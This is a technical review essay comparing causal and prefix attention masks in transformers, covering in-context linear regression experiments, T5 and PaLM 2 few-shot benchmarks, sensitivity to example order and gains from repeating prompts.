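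Shuffling gives a causal model new training data without requiring new examples, since each order presents a different view of the same ones. Overfitting therefore probably caused most of the classification gap with unshared layers. Ding and colleagues also attribute the unshared models' weaker classification scores to overfitting. The prefix model improved slightly as well, from 27.6% to 26.1%. A prefix network without position information would gain nothing from shuffling, so either this one uses position information or its results vary by a point or more between runs.

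The comparison also depended on the number of training sequences, which Ding and colleagues varied from 640 to 64,000. With few sequences, the models fit their training data perfectly but failed on new prompts. The prefix models needed fewer sequences than the causal ones to begin generalising, and in linear regression the gap between them was widest at 1,920. More data might therefore remove some of the lead the prefix models still had at 64,000. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) reports a similar dependence for a model that takes a single gradient step, whose error approaches that of the best possible estimator as the number of training tasks rises.

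### Causal transformers that come close to least squares

Garg and colleagues used 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. According to Ding and colleagues' summary, Garg and colleagues' 12-layer causal transformer does about as well as least squares from around 20 examples on. Online gradient descent would still have 36% of its initial squared error after 20 examples and 13% after 40, so it cannot describe this model either.

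Besides least squares, Garg and colleagues used two weaker baselines. The first averaged the labels of the nearest neighbours. The second estimated the weights by averaging the products $y_i\mathbf x_i$, which amounts to one full-batch gradient step from zero. In 20 dimensions, the second baseline still has 53% of the initial squared error after 40 examples, and it is much easier to beat than online gradient descent.

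Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) directly compared a transformer with an online method in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* They searched over six depths, six widths and four numbers of heads, and chose a causal transformer with 16 layers, 512 hidden units and four heads. They trained it for 500,000 updates on prompts of 40 examples. Ding and colleagues trained for 100,000 updates (100 passes through 64,000 sequences in batches of 64), using the default training settings from Akyürek and colleagues' code instead of searching for their own.

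Akyürek and colleagues compared the transformer's predictions with those of standard algorithms. They also fitted a linear function to its predictions on many inputs and compared the resulting weight vectors. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, the transformer agreed closely with least squares by both measures. It agreed much less with one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which is online gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, or with one step of full-batch gradient descent. Least squares and online gradient descent are easiest to tell apart in short prompts, because the online method with the Kaczmarz step would still have 34% of its initial squared error after eight examples but only 0.5% after 40.

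*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when the labels are noisy, the right standard is ridge regression, which gives the posterior mean if the weights and the noise are Gaussian. Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm that best matched the trained network changed with network depth and the amount of noise, and that wide and deep networks behaved like this Bayesian estimator. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) proves that a causal decoder can approximate ridge regression at every position at once.

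Akyürek and colleagues decoded the weight vector from the activations of a trained network's later layers, which is preliminary evidence that the network stores it. The residual construction never stores that vector, so this network probably uses a different design.

These causal models were also trained to predict every label from the examples before it, so they had to learn to predict well from shorter prompts, whereas Ding and colleagues' causal models were trained to predict only at the queries. Ding and colleagues' design is fair because it gives both masks the same number of training predictions, but it removes a practical advantage of causal training.

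### Newton's method, online gradient descent and LSTMs

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, examined how a causal transformer's prediction improves from layer to layer. They followed Garg and colleagues' procedure to train a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and eight heads on up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They then froze the network and trained a separate output layer for each depth to obtain a prediction after each layer.

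They compared these predictions with the iterative Newton method, which approximates the inverse of $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$ by repeating

$$\mathbf M\leftarrow 2\mathbf M-\mathbf M\,\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top\mathbf M .$$

Each Newton iteration squares the remaining error $\mathbf I-\mathbf M\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$. Gradient descent multiplies its error by a fixed matrix at every step, so each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error. In the middle of the network, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and the last layers essentially computed the least-squares solution. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

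The transformer also handled inputs that slow gradient descent. Fu and colleagues gave half of the directions 100 times the variance of the others and chose new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations. They do not claim that the transformer uses Newton's method specifically, since BFGS, another second-order method, also matched it. They add in a footnote that, according to later work, a variant of gradient descent can reach the same speed.

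A transformer with *k* + 8 layers can provably carry out *k* Newton iterations, but the proof uses full attention, while the trained network had a causal mask. In the proof, each example's position stores its input multiplied by the current estimate of the inverse, and updating that product requires a sum over all the examples. With a causal mask, each position could sum only over the examples up to its own, as in the residual construction. The theorem therefore does not explain how the trained causal network became so fast.

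A one-head version with a width of 32 could imitate least squares in 20 dimensions, but narrower ones could not. The construction from the previous section that iterates on the query would need 41 entries per position, so the trained network may use a more compact method.

Fu and colleagues give online gradient descent the step size $1/\|\mathbf x\|^2$, as in the theorem on causal fixed points. To measure how similar two algorithms are, they list each algorithm's errors after 1, 2, … , 40 examples and take the cosine between the two lists. They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the examples in order and carries a state of fixed size from one to the next.

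| | Newton | Full-batch gradient descent | Online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.806 |
| LSTM | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.954 |

A score of 0.806 may look high, but all sensible algorithms make large and similar errors when they have seen only a few examples. Exact least squares would itself score about 0.75 against online gradient descent on these problems. The transformer is hardly more similar to the online method than the least-squares solution is. (Newton's method and full-batch gradient descent have a slight advantage in the table, because the comparison picks the number of steps that fits best, whereas online gradient descent always makes one pass.)

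Unlike the transformer, the LSTM resembles the online method. Its errors were much higher than the transformer's, and a readout from the first of its ten layers was as good as one from the last. It had 5.3 million parameters to the transformer's 9.5 million, but larger LSTMs gave similar results in preliminary tests. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn roughly online, while attention gives the transformer access to any earlier example. Both networks are restricted to earlier examples, so this restriction alone does not lead to online gradient descent.

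### Telling online gradient descent from a weak full-batch solver

The regression errors that Ding and colleagues report rule out pure online gradient descent, but they do not show why the causal models do worse than the prefix models. A causal model could be partly online, or it could be a full-batch solver that needs more layers or more training. Three measurements would help distinguish these possibilities, but Ding's group made none of them on their trained models.

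With noisy labels, the excess error of online gradient descent stays near the noise variance however long the prompt is, while a full-batch solver averages the noise out. This difference is visible only in long prompts. In 16 dimensions, the two methods are still hard to tell apart with 40 examples.

Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the transformer again converged at the rate of Newton's method, this time applied to ridge regression. This does not test for an error floor, because after 40 examples in 20 dimensions, online gradient descent would still have an error of about 2.6 from the weights it has not yet learned, which would hide a floor of 0.01. It would need about 150 examples to reach that floor. Akyürek and colleagues' finding that transformers agree with Bayesian estimators on noisy data is better evidence against a floor, particularly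 if it holds in eight dimensions, where 40 examples are enough to reveal one.

Online gradient descent gives more weight to recent examples, which can be measured by changing a single label in the prompt and recording how much the prediction moves. The average squared effect of a label is multiplied by 1 − 1/*d* with each later example, where *d* is the input dimension. In a 40-example prompt with 16-dimensional inputs, the first label's average squared effect would be 8% of the last label's. A full-batch solver gives all positions the same influence on average.

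Fu and colleagues ran a related test. After *n* examples, they tested each model on an example it had already seen. The LSTM did better on recent examples than on old ones, as online gradient descent does. The transformer predicted the labels of seen examples more accurately than either the LSTM or online gradient descent. This result isn't conclusive, because attention can also find the identical input and copy its label without any regression. Changing the labels and testing on new inputs would avoid this problem.

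Online gradient descent depends on the order of the examples and full-batch gradient descent does not, so one test is to shuffle the prompt at test time and measure how much the prediction varies. Ding and colleagues shuffled only during training, which shows whether a model learns better from varied orders but not whether its predictions depend on order. A small dependence could also come from position information in the input. A model whose predictions don't vary with order may still have processed the examples one at a time, since Akyürek and colleagues prove that a causal transformer can update a ridge solution exactly with one example at a time and get the same result in any order.

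### Regression and tabular models since 2025

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies how softmax attention learns linear regression under a causal mask. Its model has a single layer, so the mask does not change the prediction for the query.

Order effects have received more attention in language models. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) finds that causally masked models answer multiple-choice questions less accurately when the context comes after the answer options, and that this gap nearly disappears in a model with bidirectional attention. The test does not vary the order of in-context examples.

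Transformers built for tables are closer to the regression problem. TabPFN takes the labelled rows of a table as in-context examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The labelled rows attend to each other, as under a prefix mask. The usual reasons for a causal mask are weak for tabular data, since the rows have no natural order and the model doesn't generate text.

*TabFlex* (2025) adapts TabPFN to much larger tables by replacing softmax attention with linear attention, using the non-causal form based on its experiments. The paper trains this model in the same way as TabPFN and compares accuracy and running time on 57 real datasets. With non-causal linear attention, computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows, so letting all the examples attend to each other remains practical even for long prompts. However, the evidence comes from classification,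 where Ding and colleagues found the smallest differences between the masks.

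## Causal and prefix language models on few-shot tasks

Instruction-tuned language models usually score higher on few-shot benchmarks with a prefix mask than with a causal one, often by three or four points. The theorem gives reason to expect such a gap, but most of it probably has another cause. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, found that full attention over the input helps a language model at least as much when the prompt contains no examples at all.

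### From regression to language

Applying the theorem to language models requires three assumptions. The first is that a model handles a new task by fitting a predictor to the examples, much as it would fit a regression. The second is that it keeps the intermediate results on the tokens of the examples, as the residual construction does, because the mask does not harm a model that iterates on the query alone. The third is that the resulting bias is large enough to reduce accuracy with the few examples that a prompt usually contains.

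The last assumption is doubtful even in regression, where the two methods differ little on very short noiseless prompts. With evenly spread inputs in 16 dimensions, five examples leave 69% of the squared error under least squares and 72% under online gradient descent. In 100 dimensions, the figures are 95.0% and 95.1%. Language models represent each token with a thousand numbers or more. The gap is wider when the inputs resemble each other, as examples of the same task may well do. Still, the theorem gives no reason to expect a large effect in five-example prompts.

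### Whether language models fit a predictor to the examples

Ding and colleagues describe two views of in-context learning. In the first, the examples help the model recall a topic or task it already knows from training. Supporters cite experiments in which models behaved much the same after researchers permuted the labels. In the second, the model runs a learning algorithm on the examples. The evidence for this view includes large models that follow the examples even when all the labels are flipped. Ding and colleagues conjecture that both views are partly right, and that a language model combines a deep representation from training with a shallow predictor fitted to the prompt.

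*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) lists other explanations of in-context learning. The model may compress the examples into a single "task vector" that steers its later processing. It may rely on induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Or it may perform a kind of Bayesian inference about which task the prompt comes from. The paper also mentions a proof that a transformer's forward pass can carry out the backward pass (the gradient computation) of a smaller transformer, but states that there is no known indication that real models do this.

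Most of the evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent comes from networks trained only on regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of training on ordinary text. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's output distribution differently. The size of the difference depended on the dataset and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

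One of their arguments is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while full-batch gradient descent does not. This argument is weak against Ding and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that a causal model performs online gradient descent, which also depends on the order.

The usual benchmarks also differ from regression. In a regression prompt, the examples are the only source of information about the weight vector. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, tests knowledge that a model acquires in training. Five solved anatomy questions show the model the format and the subject, but they contain little information about the answer to a sixth. The ability to run a perfect regression on the examples would therefore help a model little on MMLU.

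### What the example tokens contain

There is better evidence that language models do some of their computation at earlier tokens, not all of it at the final position. In the multiple-choice tests of *Lost in the Prompt Order*, placing the context after the answer options lowered the accuracy of 21 decoder-only models by an average of 14.7 points. The final position can attend to the whole prompt in either order. The models could still recall the options in 94.7% of cases with the context last, compared with 93.5% with the context first, so failure to recall the options does not explain the drop. When the context comes last, however, the option tokens cannot attend to it, and the final position apparently does not make up for the processing those tokens missed.

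These prompts contain a passage and a question instead of a series of examples. Adding five in-context examples raised accuracy by 3.1 points in the unfavourable order, which did not close the gap.

In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) placed an in-context example at different positions among nine others and compared the vectors of one of its tokens. In Flan-T5-XL, whose encoder uses full attention, the similarity between positions was typically above 0.90. In the causal model Llama2-chat-7B it was about 0.55, and the vector from the first position, where the example has no others to attend to, differed most from the rest.

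The vectors of a causal model therefore depend on which examples came before, as they would in the residual construction, but this does not show that the difference affects the answer. Xiang and colleagues took Llama's vectors from the output of the last layer, which the query cannot attend to because no layer follows. In Flan-T5 they used the output of the last encoder layer, which the decoder attends to. The two measurements are therefore not equivalent, and comparing vectors from Llama's middle layers would be more informative. A token's vector can also change because the surrounding text makes its meaning clearer, so a change does not mean that the model is storing progress on a regression.

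### T5 models trained under each mask

Ding and colleagues used Google's T5 models for their most careful comparison. The public versions have an encoder with full attention, so switching it to a causal mask after pretraining would have put the causal models at an unfair disadvantage. To avoid this, they pretrained decoder-only models from scratch on the web corpus C4, one with a causal mask and one with a prefix mask at each of three sizes, for a million steps each. They then fine-tuned every model on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, with the same mask as in pretraining.

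The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent on MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, and on BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with three examples.

| Size | MMLU, prefix | MMLU, causal | Difference | BBH, prefix | BBH, causal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.8 | 28.0 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 2.6 |
| Large | 32.0 | 26.9 | 5.1 | 32.2 | 29.8 | 2.4 |
| XL | 39.5 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 35.8 | 32.0 | 3.8 |

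The prefix model scores higher than the causal model in all six comparisons. Ding and colleagues report that the gap widens as the models grow. This is true on MMLU, but on BBH the gap narrows slightly from Base to Large.

Guessing among the four options on MMLU would give a score of 25%. At the Base size, both models are only three or four points above that, so we can learn little about either mask from comparing them. The causal model gets worse from Base to Large, and at XL it is still only 5.5 points above chance, against 14.5 for the prefix model. The causal model may improve so little with size simply because its form of pretraining was unsuitable.

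### Span corruption and the causal mask

The pretraining may have put the causal model at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues trained both T5 models by span corruption, which removes short stretches of text and trains the model to fill them in. Causal language models normally learn by predicting every next token. Span corruption computes the loss only on the missing words, so a causal model trained this way has a restricted view of the input without the extra training signal that predicting every token would provide.

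Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, measured how much this matters. They pretrained decoder-only models with 4.8 billion parameters on 168 billion tokens, using both masks and several objectives, and then fine-tuned them on a mixture of prompted tasks. They tested the models on two collections of tasks, EAI-Eval and T0-Eval, where guessing scores about 33% and 42% respectively. None of the prompts contained examples.

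| Pretraining objective | Mask | EAI-Eval | T0-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict every next token | Causal | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Predict the tokens after a prefix | Prefix | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Span corruption | Causal | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Span corruption | Prefix | 51.0 | 55.2 |

With span corruption, as in the T5 experiment, the prefix model leads by 3.9 points on EAI-Eval and 4.9 on T0-Eval. With the best objective for each mask, its lead shrinks to 0.6 and 3.8 points. When both models learn by predicting text, the causal model leads on EAI-Eval but trails on T0-Eval. Span corruption therefore probably widened the gap between the T5 models, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

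The prefix model also had a clear lead in these tests, although the prompts contained no examples. A lead of four or five points is about what Ding and colleagues found on BBH and at the Large size on MMLU. Their T5 results may therefore have little to do with how the models learn from examples. They do not report scores without examples, which would settle the question.

*UL2* (2022), from Google, also changes the objective and the attention together. It proposes a mixture of prefix prediction and several kinds of span corruption. In a decoder, an older mixture called UniLM, which includes prefix prediction, scored 9.4% better in aggregate than ordinary causal training, while a mixture of span corruption and next-token prediction scored 16.1% better. The full UL2 mixture scored 76.2% better than a GPT-like decoder. These figures are relative gains in a normalised score, not percentage points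 of accuracy. The gains vary too much between objectives for the attention mask to be the only cause, and the comparison does not isolate the mask's effect.

*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) continued the training of PaLM, an existing causal model, with the same mixture of UL2 objectives and without changing the architecture. Ding and colleagues cite the better few-shot scores of the resulting model, U-PaLM, in support of the prefix mask, but U-PaLM also had additional training with new objectives.

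### PaLM 2 and the starting point for fine-tuning

For larger models, Ding and colleagues started from PaLM 2 and changed the mask only during fine-tuning on FLAN. These are the results on MMLU with five examples:

| Model | Prefix | Causal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | 46.6 | 43.3 | 3.3 |
| Otter | 64.8 | 61.0 | 3.8 |
| Unicorn | 81.4 | 78.0 | 3.4 |

All the scores are far above chance, and the gap is nearly constant across model sizes, so these results are more reliable than the MMLU results for T5. They also contradict the idea that the gap grows with model size.

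PaLM 2's pretraining combined several objectives, including prefix prediction. Ding and colleagues consider this a relatively fair starting point because the model was trained with both types of attention. The proportions of the mixture could still favour one of them. In a footnote, they report that any model pretrained on a mixture of causal and prefix objectives tends to do better with the prefix mask, but say they do not claim this for models with purely causal pretraining. Most large language models are pretrained that way, which considerably limits the practical scope of the result.

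Later results suggest that training on a mixture of objectives is enough to give the prefix mask a small advantage. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained models with both causal and bidirectional attention, then evaluated the same weights with a causal mask and with a prefix mask. In most configurations that combined the two objectives, scores were more than one percentage point higher with the prefix mask. Because the weights are identical, the difference must come from the mask. It is smaller than the difference in PaLM 2, where each version had been fine-tuned for its own mask.

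The evidence is mixed on whether a model pretrained with a purely causal mask improves when it is fine-tuned with a prefix mask. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a causal model once with each mask. The prefix version scored 52.3 on EAI-Eval and 52.0 on T0-Eval, compared with 51.3 and 52.1 for the causal version, which they regard as no meaningful change. The T0-Eval score rose, to 54.9, only when they inserted a further stage of span-corruption training with full attention. Zhang and colleagues also switched from a causal to a prefix mask for fine-tuning, and gained several points. Their models may have had more time to adjust to the new mask, since they fine-tuned for 190,000 steps and Wang and colleagues for 10,000.

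### The same gain without examples

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the most useful for the theorem because they tested each model with and without examples. They pretrained five causal models, with 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.6 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on FLAN with either the causal mask or full attention over the input, which amounts to a prefix mask. The scores are averages over 13 tasks, mostly with five examples in the few-shot version.

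| Size | No examples, causal | No examples, prefix | Few examples, causal | Few examples, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 30.0 | 33.7 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| 1B | 43.7 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| 2B | 53.8 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| 4B | 54.6 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 56.0 |
| 8B | 58.3 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Average | 48.1 | 52.2 | 48.0 | 50.9 |

The prefix mask helps slightly less with a few examples than with none, adding 3.0 points on average rather than 4.1. At 4 billion parameters, the causal model even scores higher in the few-shot test. The prefix mask should help more with examples if causal models did worse mainly because early examples cannot attend to later ones.

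In regression, each example takes up one position, so the masks differ only in whether an example can attend to later examples. In language, an example or a question consists of many tokens, so a causal mask also prevents the beginning of a question from attending to its end. This can make the question harder to process, which explains the gain without examples.

The table also shows that the examples hardly help after fine-tuning on FLAN. The causal models average 48.1 without them and 48.0 with them, whereas before fine-tuning the examples raised their average from 26.2 to 35.3. FLAN teaches a model to follow instructions directly, so it no longer needs the examples to identify the task. After such training, a few-shot score mainly measures how well the model answers questions. All the language models Ding and colleagues tested on MMLU and BBH had been trained this way.

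### Image captions and a mask between the two

Experiments on the image-and-text model PaLI-X show the role of later examples in more detail. The model has 55 billion parameters, an encoder with full attention and a causal decoder. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it with five masks to write image captions, using four examples in each prompt, and tested it with four and eight. They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

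| Position of the example texts | Mask | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Prefix | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Encoder | Block-causal | 104.8 | 106.0 |
| Encoder | Causal | 102.3 | 104.9 |
| Decoder | Prefix | 103.9 | 104.2 |
| Decoder | Causal | 102.4 | 92.9 |

With the block-causal mask, tokens can attend to everything in their own example and in earlier examples, but not to later ones. This mask is the closest counterpart to the causal mask in the regression theorem. Switching from the causal to the block-causal mask improves the four-example score by 2.5 points, and switching from block-causal to prefix adds another 1.9. With eight examples, the gains are 1.1 and 1.5 points.

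So access to later examples seems to help separately from better attention within each example. But pretraining could again explain the result, because the encoder had used full attention from the beginning, and the block-causal mask is closer to full attention than the causal mask is. The scores would come out in this order even if the unfamiliarity of the masks were the only cause of the lower scores.

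That objection does not apply to the decoder, which was pretrained with a causal mask but scores 1.5 points higher with the prefix mask when given four examples. The difference is small for a single fine-tuning run, but familiarity with the causal mask would favor the opposite result.

With eight examples, the causal decoder loses 9.5 points while the other four versions improve. This drop would not be expected from the theorem, since the error of online gradient descent normally falls or levels off as the prompt gets longer. The causal encoder also improves over the same range, so a causal mask alone does not cause the drop. Since fine-tuning used only four examples per prompt, the decoder may have failed to generalise to longer prompts, a problem that happened not to occur with full attention here.

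### Encoder-decoder models and other recent comparisons

Causal models have done better before instruction tuning, when examples matter most. Zhang and colleagues pretrained causal and encoder-decoder models of similar sizes on the same text. The encoder-decoder models took the first half of each sequence as input and the second half as the target. At 8 billion parameters, the causal model scored 43.4 with a few examples, and the encoder-decoder scored 35.1. After fine-tuning on FLAN, the causal model scored 59.0 and the encoder-decoder 61.3.

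This result is the opposite of what a simple reading of the theorem suggests, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. The encoder-decoder also computed its loss on only half as many tokens, and it divides its layers between an encoder and a decoder. Zhang and colleagues think the causal models led because the benchmarks more closely resemble those models' pretraining, not because the models are more capable. The reversal after fine-tuning supports this explanation.

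The encoder-decoder gained more from the examples. At 8 billion parameters, the examples raised its score by 15.1 points and the causal model's by 12.2. But without examples the encoder-decoder scored only 20.0, compared with 31.1 for the causal model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their prompts without examples did not suit it. Some of its gain may therefore come from the examples showing it what form the answer should take.

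*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) converts existing causal models into encoder-decoders instead of training them from scratch. The converted model with 2 billion parameters in each half was about as good as or somewhat better than the original Gemma 2B after pretraining, and about 7% better after instruction tuning. Full attention over the input is only one of its advantages, because it also has roughly twice as many parameters, though it needs similar computation to generate an answer.

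*Project Ariadne* (2026) trains a transformer to plan the synthesis of chemical compounds from a prompt that specifies the task. It compares a causal mask with a prefix mask, which it tried because an earlier system had used an encoder with full attention. Among 24-layer models, the causal one was better for every prompt tested. With one type of prompt, the Top-10 score was 42.5% with the causal mask and 29.4% with the prefix mask, although the confidence intervals just overlap. The prompts contain no in-context examples, so this result neither supports nor refutes the theorem. It does show that full attention over a prompt does not always improve results, even when the model was trained with it.

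### Why most large models remained causal

The main technical reason is how much training signal each objective gets from a sequence. Wang and colleagues compare the share of tokens that contribute to the loss. This share is 100% for next-token prediction, 50% on average for prefix prediction with a random split (the loss excludes the prefix), and about 18% for span corruption. Processing the sequence takes about the same amount of compute in each case.

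In their experiments, losing half of the signal lowered performance only slightly. After pretraining alone, the prefix decoder scored 43.5 on EAI-Eval and the causal decoder scored 44.2. At a larger scale, Zhang and colleagues found that causal models predicted text best at almost every training compute budget, except at low budgets, where encoder-decoders did slightly better. They suggest that causal models did better because they use their training tokens more efficiently.

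Causal models can reuse keys and values, which is a further advantage, especially in long conversations, but it does not make them more efficient in every respect. When Zhang and colleagues processed one example at a time, encoder-decoders handled more examples per second than causal models of similar size, in both training and inference.

Zhang and colleagues think the causal mask became popular more because of history than because of any weakness in the alternatives. The GPT models were successful, and most developers adopted their architecture. Nothing in these accounts suggests that developers chose the causal mask because models using it learned better from examples, so its popularity is not evidence against the theorem.

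### Sensitivity to the order of the examples

Language models often change their answer when the examples in the prompt are reordered. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy differed by up to 30% between the best order and others. The result of online gradient descent also depends on the order of the examples, so this sensitivity might indicate that causal language models learn online. If so, order should matter much less in models with full attention over the input.

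Xiang and colleagues compared three prefix language models with four causal ones. They gave each test question ten examples in 20 random orders and took the most common answer as the model's final one. Among the questions with a correct final answer, they counted those that the model had answered wrongly in some orders. In SST-5, the model rates the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. For MMLU, they used the 43 subjects whose prompts were short enough. All figures are percentages.

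| Model | Attention over the input | SST-5, accuracy | SST-5, order-dependent | MMLU, accuracy | MMLU, order-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Full | 48.9 | 19.1 | 47.8 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Full | 36.4 | 6.7 | 53.0 | 11.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | Full | 55.0 | 10.1 | 53.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama-7B | Causal | 49.0 | 55.7 | 47.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-13B | Causal | 48.3 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 19.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | Causal | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 24.7 |
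| Vicuna-13B | Causal | 50.2 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 18.3 |

On both tasks, every causal model depends more on the order of the examples than every model with full attention, and the difference is very large on SST-5. The accuracies are similar, but they come from a vote over 20 orders, which hides the errors that a single bad order would cause.

The two groups differ in more than the mask. The Flan models have had instruction tuning on a wide range of tasks, and the results of Zhang and colleagues show that such models may hardly need the examples. A model that doesn't use its examples is not affected by their order. Flan-T5-XXL fits this description on SST-5, where it is the most stable model and also the least accurate. Vicuna, a version of Llama fine-tuned for chat, is somewhat more stable than Llama on SST-5, so training has an influence, though a small one in this case. Separating the effects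 of training and mask would require models that differ only in the mask, such as the pairs that Ding and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues trained, but neither team reports a test with reordered examples.

Xiang and colleagues explain the sensitivity to order by what each example can attend to. The first of the ten examples cannot attend to any of the others, while the last can attend to all of them, so changing the order changes the vectors that the query attends to. This explanation does not require any kind of gradient descent, and it would apply equally to a model that copies from similar examples or infers the task from the topic.

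They also fine-tuned causal models to make each example's vectors more similar across positions, and the models became less sensitive to the order. This doesn't clearly support their explanation, because the training also directly rewarded the models for responding similarly to different orders, which could have reduced the sensitivity by itself.

Another possible cause is a preference for nearby text. Zhang and colleagues examined the attention weights in their decoders and found that tokens attend mostly to themselves and their close neighbours. In the encoder-decoder, the generated text instead attended to a fairly constant subset of the input tokens. A model that attends more to the last examples will depend on their order, however it uses them. Full attention doesn't remove all dependence on order, since the Flan models also changed some of their answers, presumably because they still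 receive information about position.

Under online gradient descent, an example's influence should decline steadily with each example that follows it, which is a more specific prediction than sensitivity to order. One could check this by changing single labels, as in the test suggested for regression models. Xiang and colleagues measured how often the answer changes but did not identify which examples are responsible, so their results cannot distinguish online learning from the other explanations.

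## Letting examples see later ones: repeated prompts, changed masks and exact solvers

Repeating the prompt makes causal language models more accurate on many tasks. If models learn from examples by online gradient descent, repetition should help, but the published gains come mainly from prompts without in-context examples. These gains show that tokens benefit from access to later text, but they are weak evidence of how a model learns from examples. Recurrent layers designed to perform online regression give more direct evidence about online gradient descent. In one comparison, a layer that solves the least-squares problem at every token predicted text slightly better than layers that take a single online step.

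### A second reading in the constructed model

If the constructed causal stack receives the same *n* examples twice, followed by the query, every position still approaches its own fixed point, and the fixed points still follow the Kaczmarz update from one position to the next. The second copy therefore acts as a second sweep through the same equations.

In the three-example prompt, the first sweep ends with the weights at (2, 2). The second starts with the input (1, 0), whose label is 1. The weights predict 2, and correcting this error gives (1, 2), the true weight vector. The other two examples then have no error, so the weights stay the same.

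Repeating the prompt helps only if the stack has enough layers. With two copies and η/n = 1/2 as before, the query's weight vector is (4, 5) after one layer, (0.75, 0.5) after two and (1, 1.75) after three. A single copy gives a more accurate vector after one or two layers and a less accurate one after three. In the special case where the stack finishes the online computation in *n* layers with one copy, it needs 2*n* layers with two.

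The second copy does not help a prefix stack, because counting every example twice does not change the least-squares solution. It can even do harm, because doubling the number of terms in the sum has the same effect as doubling the step size, which would make the prefix stack diverge in this example.

Noisy labels limit how much repeating the prompt helps. If every input is the number 1, the answer is still the last label, however often the prompt repeats. With more dimensions, the sweeps can settle into a cycle. Changing the third label from 2 to 3 leaves no weight vector that fits all three examples, and the least-squares solution becomes (0.67, 2.67). The first sweep then ends at (2, 3) and every later one at (0.5, 3), so a second sweep helps but a third adds nothing. In long noisy prompts, even a second sweep doesn't help, because the excess error reaches its floor by the end of the first.

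The theory also predicts that repeating a short prompt helps little. With five noiseless examples in 16 dimensions, online gradient descent is already so close to least squares that no number of repetitions could remove more than about 3% of the initial squared error. Repetition could help more with 40 examples, where a second reading would reduce the expected error from 0.40 to about 0.03 if a repeated example were as useful as a new one.

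### Repeated prompts in language models

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran the largest test of repetition in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. In February and March 2025, they sent each request once or twice in a row to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The seven benchmarks cover science questions, mathematics and two artificial list tasks. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, so there were 70 combinations of model and test.

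When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 47 of the 70 combinations and significantly worse results in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce losses as often as wins. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve results, so the gains do not come from the extra computation on a longer input.

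The pattern of gains fits the explanation that repetition helps by letting the model process each part of the prompt with access to the rest. Multiple-choice scores rose more when the options came before the question, an order in which a causal model processes the options without access to the question. The most extreme result comes from a task in which a list of 50 names is followed by a request for the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. Neither this task nor the multiple-choice prompts that the paper prints have input-label pairs or a function to infer.

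A third copy should help little if the second already gives tokens access to the whole prompt. It made no difference on most tasks, but often helped substantially on the two list tasks. Online gradient descent on noiseless examples would also keep improving with each copy, but it cannot explain the gain on the list tasks because they have no examples to fit.

With step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt won only 5 of 28 comparisons, lost one and tied the rest. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because reasoning models often begin by restating the request themselves. The large gains may therefore matter less for models that reason by default.

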